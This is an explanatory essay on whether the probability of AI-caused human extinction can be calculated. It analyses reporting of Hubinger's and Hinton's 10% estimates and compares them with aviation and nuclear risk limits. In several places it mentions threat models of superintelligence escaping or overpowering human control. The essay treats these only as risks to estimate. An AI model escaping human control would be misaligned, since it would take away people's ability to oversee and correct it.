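# Can the Probability of an AI Catastrophe Be Calculated?

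## What does a 10% chance of AI catastrophe mean?

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it may cause a catastrophe, which here means a very large loss of life. The worst case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many of them estimate the probability of this worst case, and such an estimate is informally called P(doom). In September 2026, one of these estimates alarmed politicians and major news organisations, as Scripps News described in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

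The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned, accusing Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied on X that AI really could kill all humans and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans. But he said in a follow-up, reported in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), that present chatbots carry a low extinction risk. He was worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive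 self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems.

On 9 September, the BBC Newsnight presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he too would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10% (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and 1% "very foolish". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes more of the same answer, in which he said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, because people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves.

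### What the figure leaves open

To agree or disagree with "more than 10%," a reader needs to know the event, the deadline, the conditions, and whose probability it is. News outlets changed three of these within days as they retold Hubinger's post.

The event stayed roughly the same, though its wording is loose. Read literally, a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone is the chance that AI becomes able to. Most people took it as the chance that AI actually does so, which is surely what Hubinger meant. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told reporters in a story carried by Scripps News that he too means literally everyone. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people also count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society as doom.

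A different "10%" was in circulation at the same time. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* attributes it to more than 270 experts in a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and there the event is over one million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years. One million people is about one in 8,300 of those now alive, and the financial loss would qualify without a single death. (The 10% is itself shaky. A chart in Scribner's article, apparently from the same survey, has values from 12.8% to 21.5% depending on the type of risk.)

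Reports of a forecast can easily get its deadline wrong. Hubinger's 10% estimate covers the decade ending in September 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period correctly in the article, but the summary above it uses "this decade", which usually means the years to the end of 2029. If we assume, only for comparison, that the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year, and the chance of extinction by the end of 2029 is about 3.4%. A reader of the summary would think Hubinger put that chance at 10%, about three times as high. The even spread is artificial, since someone who fears superintelligence will put most of the risk in the years after it exists, but an estimate that spreads the risk differently still has to include a deadline.

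Hinton has also shortened his window. It was once 30 to 50 years, later 10 to 20, and is now perhaps ten or fewer, according to a Chinese report of the BBC interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). Someone who kept to 10% while shortening the window from forty years to ten would have quadrupled their estimate of the yearly risk without changing the headline figure.

The conditions matter because a probability of catastrophe usually has another probability inside it. Write S for "someone builds superintelligence before the deadline" and C for the catastrophe. If C can only come about through S, then

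P(C) = P(S) × P(C given S).

Two people can both put the chance of AI catastrophe at about 10% yet disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. One may think superintelligence is 90% likely, with an 11% chance of catastrophe if it comes. The other may think it is only 20% likely, but with a 50% chance of catastrophe. Their disagreement matters to a government deciding whether to spend its effort on preventing superintelligence or on making it safe.

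Hubinger attached no condition to his figure in the post, so it presumably already accounts for the chance that superintelligence never arrives and the chance that somebody solves alignment in time. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported it as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", which is a much weaker claim. Someone who believed this and also thought it 90% likely that proper safeguards will arrive and work perfectly would put the overall risk at 1%.

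Hubinger gave the 10% figure as his own estimate, writing "I personally", although he wrote "we" when he said that AI could kill everyone. Financial Express noted that Anthropic has not adopted the figure. The Los Angeles Times summary nevertheless attributed it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", and 凤凰网 attributed it to Coxon, whose widely quoted posts contain no percentage. When a presenter read somebody else's 10% estimate to Hinton, he judged it not unreasonable, but NDTV later wrote that he "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". Someone who read all these reports might think that several experts had each arrived at 10%, when only Hubinger had volunteered the number.

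Maxwell's headline also omitted the "greater than" sign. Hubinger gave only a lower bound, which 11% and 90% both satisfy. His full claim is that in September 2026 he was more than 10% confident, without assuming any condition, that AI would kill every human by September 2036.

### An estimate of a risk and a limit on it

A risk estimate is how likely a harm is judged to be, and a risk threshold is how likely it may be before an activity must stop or change. Evidence can raise or lower an estimate, but a threshold also depends on what people value: how much the activity is worth to them, who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it, and what they could do instead. Two people can therefore agree on the estimate and still set very different thresholds.

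In public debate, people switch between using "10%" as an estimate of the risk and using it to mean that the risk is too high to accept, sometimes within a sentence. The best-known case is from October 2026, when the Guardian asked Hinton about critics of his predictions. He said that if you learned that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you would not get on. Constantin (2026) reports the remark in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, and Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes his next sentence: "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk." The 10% in the example is an estimate, but the refusal to board depends on a threshold that Hinton never states. We learn only that it is below 10%, so it could be 5% or one in a million.

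The bus analogy was partly an answer to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang had called Hinton's figure "not grounded on science" and, as Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports, said that a claim is not scientific just because it comes from a scientist. The analogy doesn't address his complaint that nothing supports the estimate, because it assumes the passenger already has the 10%, presumably from someone who knows about buses. Hinton did address the complaint elsewhere. He told CNN that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before, so Huang had no basis for his own confidence that extinction by 2030 is all but impossible. This is a fair objection, but it also applies to Hinton's figure.

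Confusing the probability of a catastrophe with the limit on acceptable risk leads to two mistakes. If a critic shows that the true figure is nearer 2% than 10%, he may seem to have justified continuing AI development, yet hardly anyone would board a bus with a 2% chance of crashing either. The opposite mistake is to take "10% is alarming" to mean that anything below 10% is acceptable. International Business Times Australia ended its article by asking whether 10% is "a planning number or a guess that should halt a race". The answer depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the article does not propose a limit.

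### Where a probability can come from

People use the same percentage sign for numbers with quite different origins.

Some probabilities are observed frequencies. A commuter who has caught the same train on 200 mornings and found it late on 20 of them can say that it has a 10% chance of being late tomorrow. She needs a reference class, the set of past cases from which she takes the probability. She also needs tomorrow to resemble those cases, so a new timetable would make the figure unreliable.

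Other probabilities are deduced from a model that people trust. In a lottery where the machine draws six balls out of 49, there are 13,983,816 possible combinations, so one ticket has a chance of about one in 14 million of matching all six. We can calculate this without watching any draws. The calculation relies on every ball being equally likely to come out, so if someone has tampered with the machine, the answer will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

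The remaining kind of probability is a degree of belief, which expresses how confident a person is, whether or not it is based on a frequency. A woman whose brother has a new girlfriend might put 30% on a wedding within two years. She has no repeated trials of this couple to count and no theory from which to derive the number, but it still isn't arbitrary. If she gives the wedding 30%, she has to give 70% to no wedding, and she should think it fair to stake £3 to win £7 on the wedding. If she makes hundreds of such judgements, the events to which she gives 30% ought to happen about 30% of the time, which forecasters call calibration.

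In practice, a forecast can combine all three, as when a weather forecaster uses physics, past records and some judgement. But Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are almost entirely degrees of belief. Scribner reports that Hinton told CNN in August that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Hinton says nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and his reason amounts to saying that there are no earlier cases of people building something smarter than themselves and no trusted theory of what happens when they do. The usual checks on beliefs, betting and calibration, are also weaker here. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and with only one humanity, forecasters can't compare their probabilities with how often extinction happens.

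Hinton says nobody can give a sensible estimate, yet he also calls 1% foolish. The most charitable reading is that an estimate of 1% means being 99% sure that all will be well, and he thinks nobody knows enough to be that sure. But ignorance alone does not make a probability higher. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance that aliens land next year either, and 1% would be far too high. So Hinton also needs positive reasons for worry. He and Hubinger point to AI that can design viruses, mount cyberattacks or cause chaos just by talking to people, and to the lack of any plan for aligning superintelligence. People could dispute whether these reasons are strong enough to rule out 1%. Even if they are, they do not obviously favour 10% over 5% or 40%.

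### Five tests of a meaningful calculation

The lottery and train examples show what calculating a probability requires beyond reporting a belief. A calculation of the chance of an AI catastrophe should meet five tests.

1. **A defined event.** A stranger should be able to tell, when the deadline comes, whether the event happened. Extinction does well here, apart from the cause. If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a plague, some speakers would blame the AI and others the terrorists.
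2. **A stated method.** The steps from evidence to number should be open to view, so that a critic can attack a step and need not attack the person. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor whom Scripps News quotes, wants a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences before anyone makes policy. Soares thinks the details are beside the point, since a superintelligence would find methods that humans cannot imagine. If he is right, a method that adds up the known routes to disaster will come out too low, and it will be hard to know by how much.
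3. **Results that others can reproduce.** A second team with the same method and the same evidence should get about the same number. Two experts who both happen to say 10% have not reproduced anything.
4. **At least partial checks against outcomes.** Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, also in Scripps News, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Waiting will not do much to meet that objection. If humanity is alive in September 2036, a person who said 1% will have given that outcome a probability of 99%, and a person who said 10% will have given it 90%. The evidence favours the first by 1.1 to 1, which is next to nothing. (It would count by 90 to 1 against someone who had said 99%.) Useful checks therefore have to come from smaller events along the way, or from the same forecaster's record on other questions.
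5. **An error range narrow enough to matter for a decision.** How narrow depends on the threshold. For a passenger who will accept one chance in 10,000 of a crash, a range from 2% to 40% is perfectly adequate, since every value in it keeps her off the bus. A range from one in a billion to 40% gives her no answer.

The lottery passes all five tests. Hubinger's post passes the first reasonably well and fails the next three. He gave no method that anyone could repeat or check, and Financial Express said there was no hard data behind the claim. This is not a criticism of him, since he did not present the figure as a calculation, and people act sensibly on uncalculated beliefs every day. The fifth test is less clear. "More than 10%" has no upper limit, but anyone whose limit for acceptable risk is below 10% could decide using the lower bound alone, if there were good reason to trust it. Hubinger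 gave two reasons for his figure: nobody yet has a plan to align superintelligence, and recursive self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic expected. Both are reasons to worry, but someone could accept them and still put the risk at 3%.

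## How do aviation and nuclear power set numerical limits on disaster?

Aviation and nuclear power have used explicit risk thresholds for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides, at the planning stage, how much risk is acceptable, then estimates the risk and compares the two. The order matters because an organisation that started with the estimate could always set the threshold slightly above it.

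### One in a billion per flight hour

US rules require manufacturers to design airliners so that every catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, defines this in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) as a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limits are looser for less severe conditions, at about one in 10 million per flight hour for a hazardous condition and one in 100,000 for a major one.

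The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British aviation officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that on Concorde all such faults together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. To check this, someone would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which proved impractical. So the officials assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

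10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

None of these three factors measures how much risk passengers would accept. One is a past accident rate, another is a rough estimate, and older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309*, calls the figure of 100 an arbitrary assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would exceed the overall target by a factor of three. The FAA has nevertheless kept the Concorde values, because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. That service record is a good reason to keep the limit, but it did not exist when the limit was set. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Europe's regulator now plans to apply the limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

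At the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, a single failure condition has about a 6% chance of ever occurring in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours. If 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit, they would cause about six disasters on average over the fleet's 60 million hours. A real design therefore has to do much better than the limit on most of its failure conditions to have a tolerable record. The FAA warns that its values are not accident-rate goals, and it accepts a calculated figure up to three times the limit because data on how often components fail are seldom precise.

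To be approved, an aircraft must do more than meet the numerical limit. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer can't let an aircraft depend on one bolt by arguing that the bolt breaks only once in 100 billion hours. There is a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but the FAA forbids manufacturers to use probabilities to make that case. If experience indicates that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the rule.

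The FAA does not try to calculate every risk. It thinks putting probabilities on mistakes by pilots and mechanics is infeasible. Instead, specialists check that the crew will notice a warning and can respond in time, and manufacturers may then assume in their analysis that the crew will do so. Emergency evacuations can start in so many ways that the FAA could not define scenarios for manufacturers to analyse. It therefore exempted evacuation equipment from the probability rules and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Manufacturers have to consider external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage.

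The assumption about pilots failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. Software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down on the reading of one faulty sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it, so it rated the hazard as less than catastrophic, and neither the one-in-a-billion limit nor the ban on single failures applied. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had put the hazard in the wrong category before the calculation began, so the analysis could fail even if every probability was multiplied correctly. In a 2020 law on aircraft certification, Congress instructed the FAA to have manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilot response times, and the FAA's 2024 guidance carries this out.

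### Tolerable risk in Britain and the United States

Britain's limits grew out of a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. The inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish its thinking on risk for discussion. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British reactors, HSE responded in 1988 with a paper on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations. The approach spread to other industries, and in 2001, after a consultation, HSE made it general policy in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

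The policy divides risks into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this division to the 1992 version of the nuclear paper. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below a much lower limit is "broadly acceptable". People may run a risk between the two limits only if they have made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

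| Where it applies | Event | Level | What the level means |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, all industries | Death of a given worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | Upper limit of tolerable risk |
| UK, all industries | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | Upper limit of tolerable risk |
| UK, all industries | Death of a given person | 1 in a million a year | Broadly acceptable below this |
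| UK, major industrial sites | One accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | Intolerable above this |
| UK, nuclear sites | One accident that kills 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | Level that a new site should at least meet |
| US, nuclear reactors | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Goal |
| US and Europe, airliners | One catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Guideline for showing compliance |

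HSE set the limit for workers at about the risk in the most dangerous ordinary occupations. It made the limit for the public ten times stricter because people who live beside a chemical works have the risk imposed on them and aren't paid for it. Limits on individual risk aren't enough, though, because they don't account for how many people a single accident could kill. Suppose 5,000 people live near a site where one explosion, with a chance of one in 20,000 a year, would kill them all. Each person's risk is half the limit for the public, but few people would find the site acceptable. HSE therefore added the criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more, based on the risk society had been prepared to tolerate at Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and gas installations in the Thames estuary.

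Most regulatory work concerns the middle region. Under ALARP, a company must pay for a safety improvement unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a better valve would prevent an expected 0.001 deaths a year for 20 years, or 0.02 deaths altogether. HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the benefit is worth £20,000. The company would normally have to buy the valve at £40,000, but it could refuse at £2 million. An owner who ignores a cheap improvement can therefore be breaking the law even if the site's risk is well below the upper limit.

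For nuclear sites, the ONR keeps the tolerability approach "at the heart of our framework" and adds numerical targets. Its target for an accident that kills 100 or more people is 20 times stricter than HSE's criterion for 50 or more, and it also sets a more ambitious objective of one in 10 million a year. Inspectors use these targets as benchmarks when judging a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a site is safe enough for its intended use.

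The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) 1986 policy holds that a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in a nuclear plant accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. If the risk from other accidents is about one in 2,000 a year, the risk from the plant may be at most one in 2 million a year. Predicting deaths requires knowledge of winds, evacuation and medicine as well as the reactor, so the NRC uses damage to the reactor core as a more convenient stand-in. Its goal is less than one such event per 10,000 reactor-years (ten reactors running for a year make ten reactor-years). Core damage need not kill anyone, since a reactor's containment building may hold the radioactive material in.

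The aviation limit is numerically about 100,000 times smaller than the goal for core damage, mostly because it is set per flight hour and the reactor goal is set per year. The Concorde target for all system failures together was one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and only just meets this target has about one chance in 3,300 of such an accident each year. On this annual basis, the reactor goal is about three times stricter. The two events are hardly comparable, though, because a severe airliner accident usually kills everyone on board, while core damage may ruin a reactor without killing anyone.

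### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers can't check a limit of one in a billion by watching a single aircraft, so they use probabilistic risk assessment. They map the paths to an accident, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a 1975 study of American reactors was the first to do this systematically for complex accidents, using two kinds of diagram.

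An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each later step into the possible outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. If the emergency cooling system then fails one time in 1,000, the chance of core damage by this route is one in a million a year. If the containment building then leaks one time in ten, the chance of a large radioactive release is one in 10 million a year. A real nuclear assessment may have thousands of such sequences, and analysts also model the harm to people and the environment outside the plant.

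A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as "emergency cooling fails", and works backwards through its possible causes to parts whose failure rates are known. If either of two unlikely faults would be enough to cause the event, their probabilities roughly add. If both have to happen and they are independent, the probabilities multiply. Engineers can therefore calculate a very small probability by multiplying larger ones that they can measure, but this step can also produce their worst errors if the faults are not independent.

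Take an aircraft system with two channels, where either channel alone can do the job. Each channel fails with a probability of one in 10,000 per hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or one in 100 million. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a leak that soaks the two computers or a power cut that stops them. The chance of losing both in this way is

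0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million. The double failure has become about 100 times more likely, and the independent failures now hardly matter. Adding a third channel would help very little. On paper it would cut the chance of three independent failures to one in a trillion, but if the same leak reached all three computers, the true figure would still be about one in a million.

For this reason, the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. If losing both channels would be catastrophic, the design in the example isn't allowed, whatever the calculated total. Manufacturers have to search the aircraft zone by zone for anything that could affect several channels at once, including fire, leaking fluids, burst tyres, lightning, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

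Hidden failures can cause a similar error in the calculation. If only a check every 1,000 hours can reveal that a backup channel has failed, the backup will be dead about 5% of the time. The chance per hour of losing the main channel while the backup is dead is then about 5 × 10⁻⁶, 500 times the figure for independent failures of both channels in the same hour. Where a manufacturer can't eliminate a hidden failure, one method the FAA accepts is to multiply its failure rate by the time it can go unnoticed and keep the result at or below one in 1,000. For this backup, that means a check every ten hours.

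Nuclear regulators don't rely on probabilities alone either. They also require a pass-or-fail analysis of a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a major break in a coolant pipe, as Touzet and colleagues describe. Under pessimistic assumptions, the plant has to keep its fuel temperature and other quantities within set limits, no matter how unlikely the pipe is to break.

### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

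If both channels in the example run the same program, a mistake in that program is a common cause of failure, because the same input will make both channels fail. Even so, the aviation industry deliberately does not give software its own probability in an aircraft's fault tree.

Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software that can't affect safety, and they determine how rigorous the development has to be. The standard consists of objectives, activities for meeting them and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met (FAA, *AC 20-115D*). Level A involves 71 objectives and Level D involves 26. Engineers have to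 show, for example, that the program does everything in its requirements and that their tests have exercised every part of its logic.

The FAA accepts this approach because nobody can list all the states a complex system might get into, so nobody can test it exhaustively. For mistakes made in development, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, translates "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A. A calculated figure of one in a billion for a computerised flight-control system therefore covers the physical failure of its parts but not mistakes in the code, for which there is only a judgement that the developers were careful enough.

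Daniels and Tudor defend the refusal to calculate. Code doesn't wear out as metal parts do, and a program that fails on some input will fail every time it gets that input in the same circumstances. In one of their examples, a program mishandles 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it will run perfectly for about 35,000 hours and appear extremely reliable, then fail on 29 February 2020.

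Their opponents reply that nobody knows in advance when the fatal input will come, so it makes sense to treat the failure as random. IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, accepts statistical evidence of this kind. The reply seems right in that a person can have a degree of belief about when a faulty program will fail. But past running time supports a number only if future inputs resemble past ones, and in the leap-year case they don't. The amount of testing needed to support a figure of one in a billion is another problem.

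Another idea is to have separate teams write separate programs, in the hope that they won't make the same mistakes. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Each program was very reliable, but as Daniels and Tudor recount, two or more failed on the same test much more often than if their failures had been independent. People working separately had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. A later analysis of the same data still found that three programs deciding by majority vote were five to nine times more reliable than one, so the method helps, though much less than multiplying the programs' failure probabilities would suggest.

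*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* lists malfunction and unintended function among the failures that analysts have to consider, and notes that they are often more serious than a loss of function. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX was an example, since the aircraft would have been much safer if the program had switched itself off.

### How the predictions turned out

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites, which annoyed many people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and useful. However, it couldn't tell whether the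 probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the stated error margins were far too narrow. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable.

Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident helped the reputation of Rasmussen's method. Touzet and colleagues explain that it involved a string of equipment failures and human errors, a combination that the probabilistic method could represent but the older pass-or-fail analysis had struggled to predict. The nuclear industry used the method much more in the years after the accident, even though the regulator had disowned its best-known result. The two reactions are compatible because an analysis can be good at finding a plant's weak points even if its final total is off by a factor of ten.

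The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to expect one core melt at Rasmussen's rate. Three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores, three of them at Fukushima. If Rasmussen's rate had been right everywhere, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 8%, and the chance of five or more melted cores about 0.4%. The second calculation treats the Fukushima reactors as independent, but a single tsunami knocked out the cooling for all three. Common-cause failures like this make accidents more likely and also make the record hard to interpret.

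Comparing Rasmussen's estimate with the worldwide record is also somewhat unfair, because he studied two American designs and Chernobyl was a very different reactor. The United States has had one core melt at a large power reactor in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At his estimated rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is about 22%. So the American record doesn't refute his estimate, but a rate five times higher would fit it better. The worldwide count also depends on the definition of a core melt, since a broader one would include the partial fuel melts at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Half a century of operation has roughly settled only the order of magnitude of the rate.

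The Space Shuttle allows a much sharper test. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, asked people at NASA how likely they were to lose a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers said about one in 100, and managers said about one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

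NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, or about one in 68. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about 39% on the engineers' figure and about one in a million on the managers'. Few disputes about the probability of a disaster have been settled so clearly. This one could be settled because the shuttle flew often enough and the two figures differed by a factor of a thousand. If the managers had claimed one in 200, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 15%, so the same record would have been weak evidence against their figure.

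The managers also had evidence from earlier flights. Before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and before Columbia, foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. Each time the crew returned safely, it became easier to treat the damage as normal. A near miss can show that a system has a safety margin or that only luck prevented an accident, and the people at NASA who decided between these explanations also had to keep to a launch schedule.

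### What makes these numbers usable

A limit like one in a billion is useful largely because of the conditions around it. Aircraft designers know every part of their machine and what it is for, so they can ask what would happen if each part failed. Most new airliners also closely resemble earlier ones. For a simple, conventional system, the FAA may accept engineering judgement and a good service record on similar aircraft without any calculation.

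Analysts also have data to put into the calculations. Manufacturers know from tests and service roughly how often a pump or sensor fails, and the FAA has had the Netherlands Aerospace Centre study how often aircraft meet conditions such as icing. The figures are imprecise, and where they are doubtful the FAA asks for a pessimistic assumption or proof that the conclusion doesn't depend on them. A manufacturer can check a new system often at first, then less often as experience builds up. Each year of flying adds many small failures, almost none of them fatal, which analysts can compare with their predictions long before an accident happens.

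Someone other than the builder has to be able to reject the risk estimate. NASA built the shuttle, estimated its risk and judged whether that risk was acceptable, and no outside regulator could stop a launch. The Lewis group, by contrast, could tell the NRC that the agency's own study was overconfident, and the NRC acted on the criticism. The FAA is only partly independent of manufacturers, since it lets their employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A regulator also has to be willing to act when the estimated risk is too high. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

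## Can those limits be applied to AI?

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, asked readers of the New York Times whether they would board an aircraft if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board.

The three writers took their proportions from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. It asked people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences how likely it was that humans would fail to control future advanced AI, and that this would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the species. The median answer was 10%. The question set no deadline and included outcomes in which everybody survives but humanity no longer runs its own affairs. Unlike engineers assessing an aircraft they had built,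 the respondents were assessing AI that does not exist yet. Comparing the survey result to the risk of a single flight made it sound much more definite than it was.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives a version of the aircraft comparison in which Boeing's head of safety announces before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This is closer to what Hubinger said, because he was worried about future superintelligence. A passenger could sensibly take today's flight and still object to the next generation.

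Like Hinton's bus, neither story gives the reader's limit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has proposed one. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if a one-in-10-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In December 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he put the acceptable risk at about one in 100 million a year and compared it with the background risk from asteroids (PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*).

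These are two different arguments for the same number. In the asteroid argument, a new risk is acceptable if it is no larger than one that already exists in nature. The nuclear argument starts from a limit for a much smaller disaster and makes it 10 to 100 times stricter, although extinction would kill tens of millions of times more people than an accident with 100 deaths. It is also uncertain which nuclear limit to start from. One in 10 million matches the ONR's more ambitious objective for accidents that kill 100 or more, but the American goal for core damage is 1,000 times looser. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives Russell's nuclear figure as one in a million.

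Russell has also given very different figures for how far AI exceeds his limit. In the 2025 article he called AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, and Koch reports a factor of 10 million. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying "10 to 50 million" in New Delhi in February 2026, after he mentioned engineers who put the risk at 60 or 70%. Dividing Hubinger's 10% by Russell's limit of one in 100 million gives 10 million, but the 10% covers ten years and the limit covers one, so the annual factor is about one million.

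Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked for an estimate instead of a limit. In May 2025 he called on AI companies to calculate the Compton constant, the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control (News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*). He named it after Arthur Compton, who considered the odds of a runaway fusion reaction before the first atomic bomb test. The research behind the proposal examines how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Tegmark told companies it was not enough to say "we feel good about it", and he hopes that a method shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety (PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*). A Compton constant would differ from P(extinction), since people might lose control of an AI and survive.

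### How far 10% exceeds each limit

The industry limits use different units, so Hubinger's figure must be converted to compare it with each of them. The conversion makes the numbers comparable, but no regulator has set any of these limits for AI. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year, or 1.2 in a million per hour. The table uses 10%, although Hubinger said "more than" 10%.

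| Rule, if applied to human extinction | Limit | 10% in ten years exceeds it by | Chance per decade that would just meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde target for all system failures together | 1 in 10 million per hour | 12 times | 1 in 110 |
| UK limit on the risk to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| Aviation limit for one failure condition | 1 in a billion per hour | 1,200 times | 1 in 11,000 |
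| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 million times | 1 in 10 million |
| UK limit for an accident with 50 deaths, scaled to 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion a year | 8 billion times | 1 in 80 billion |

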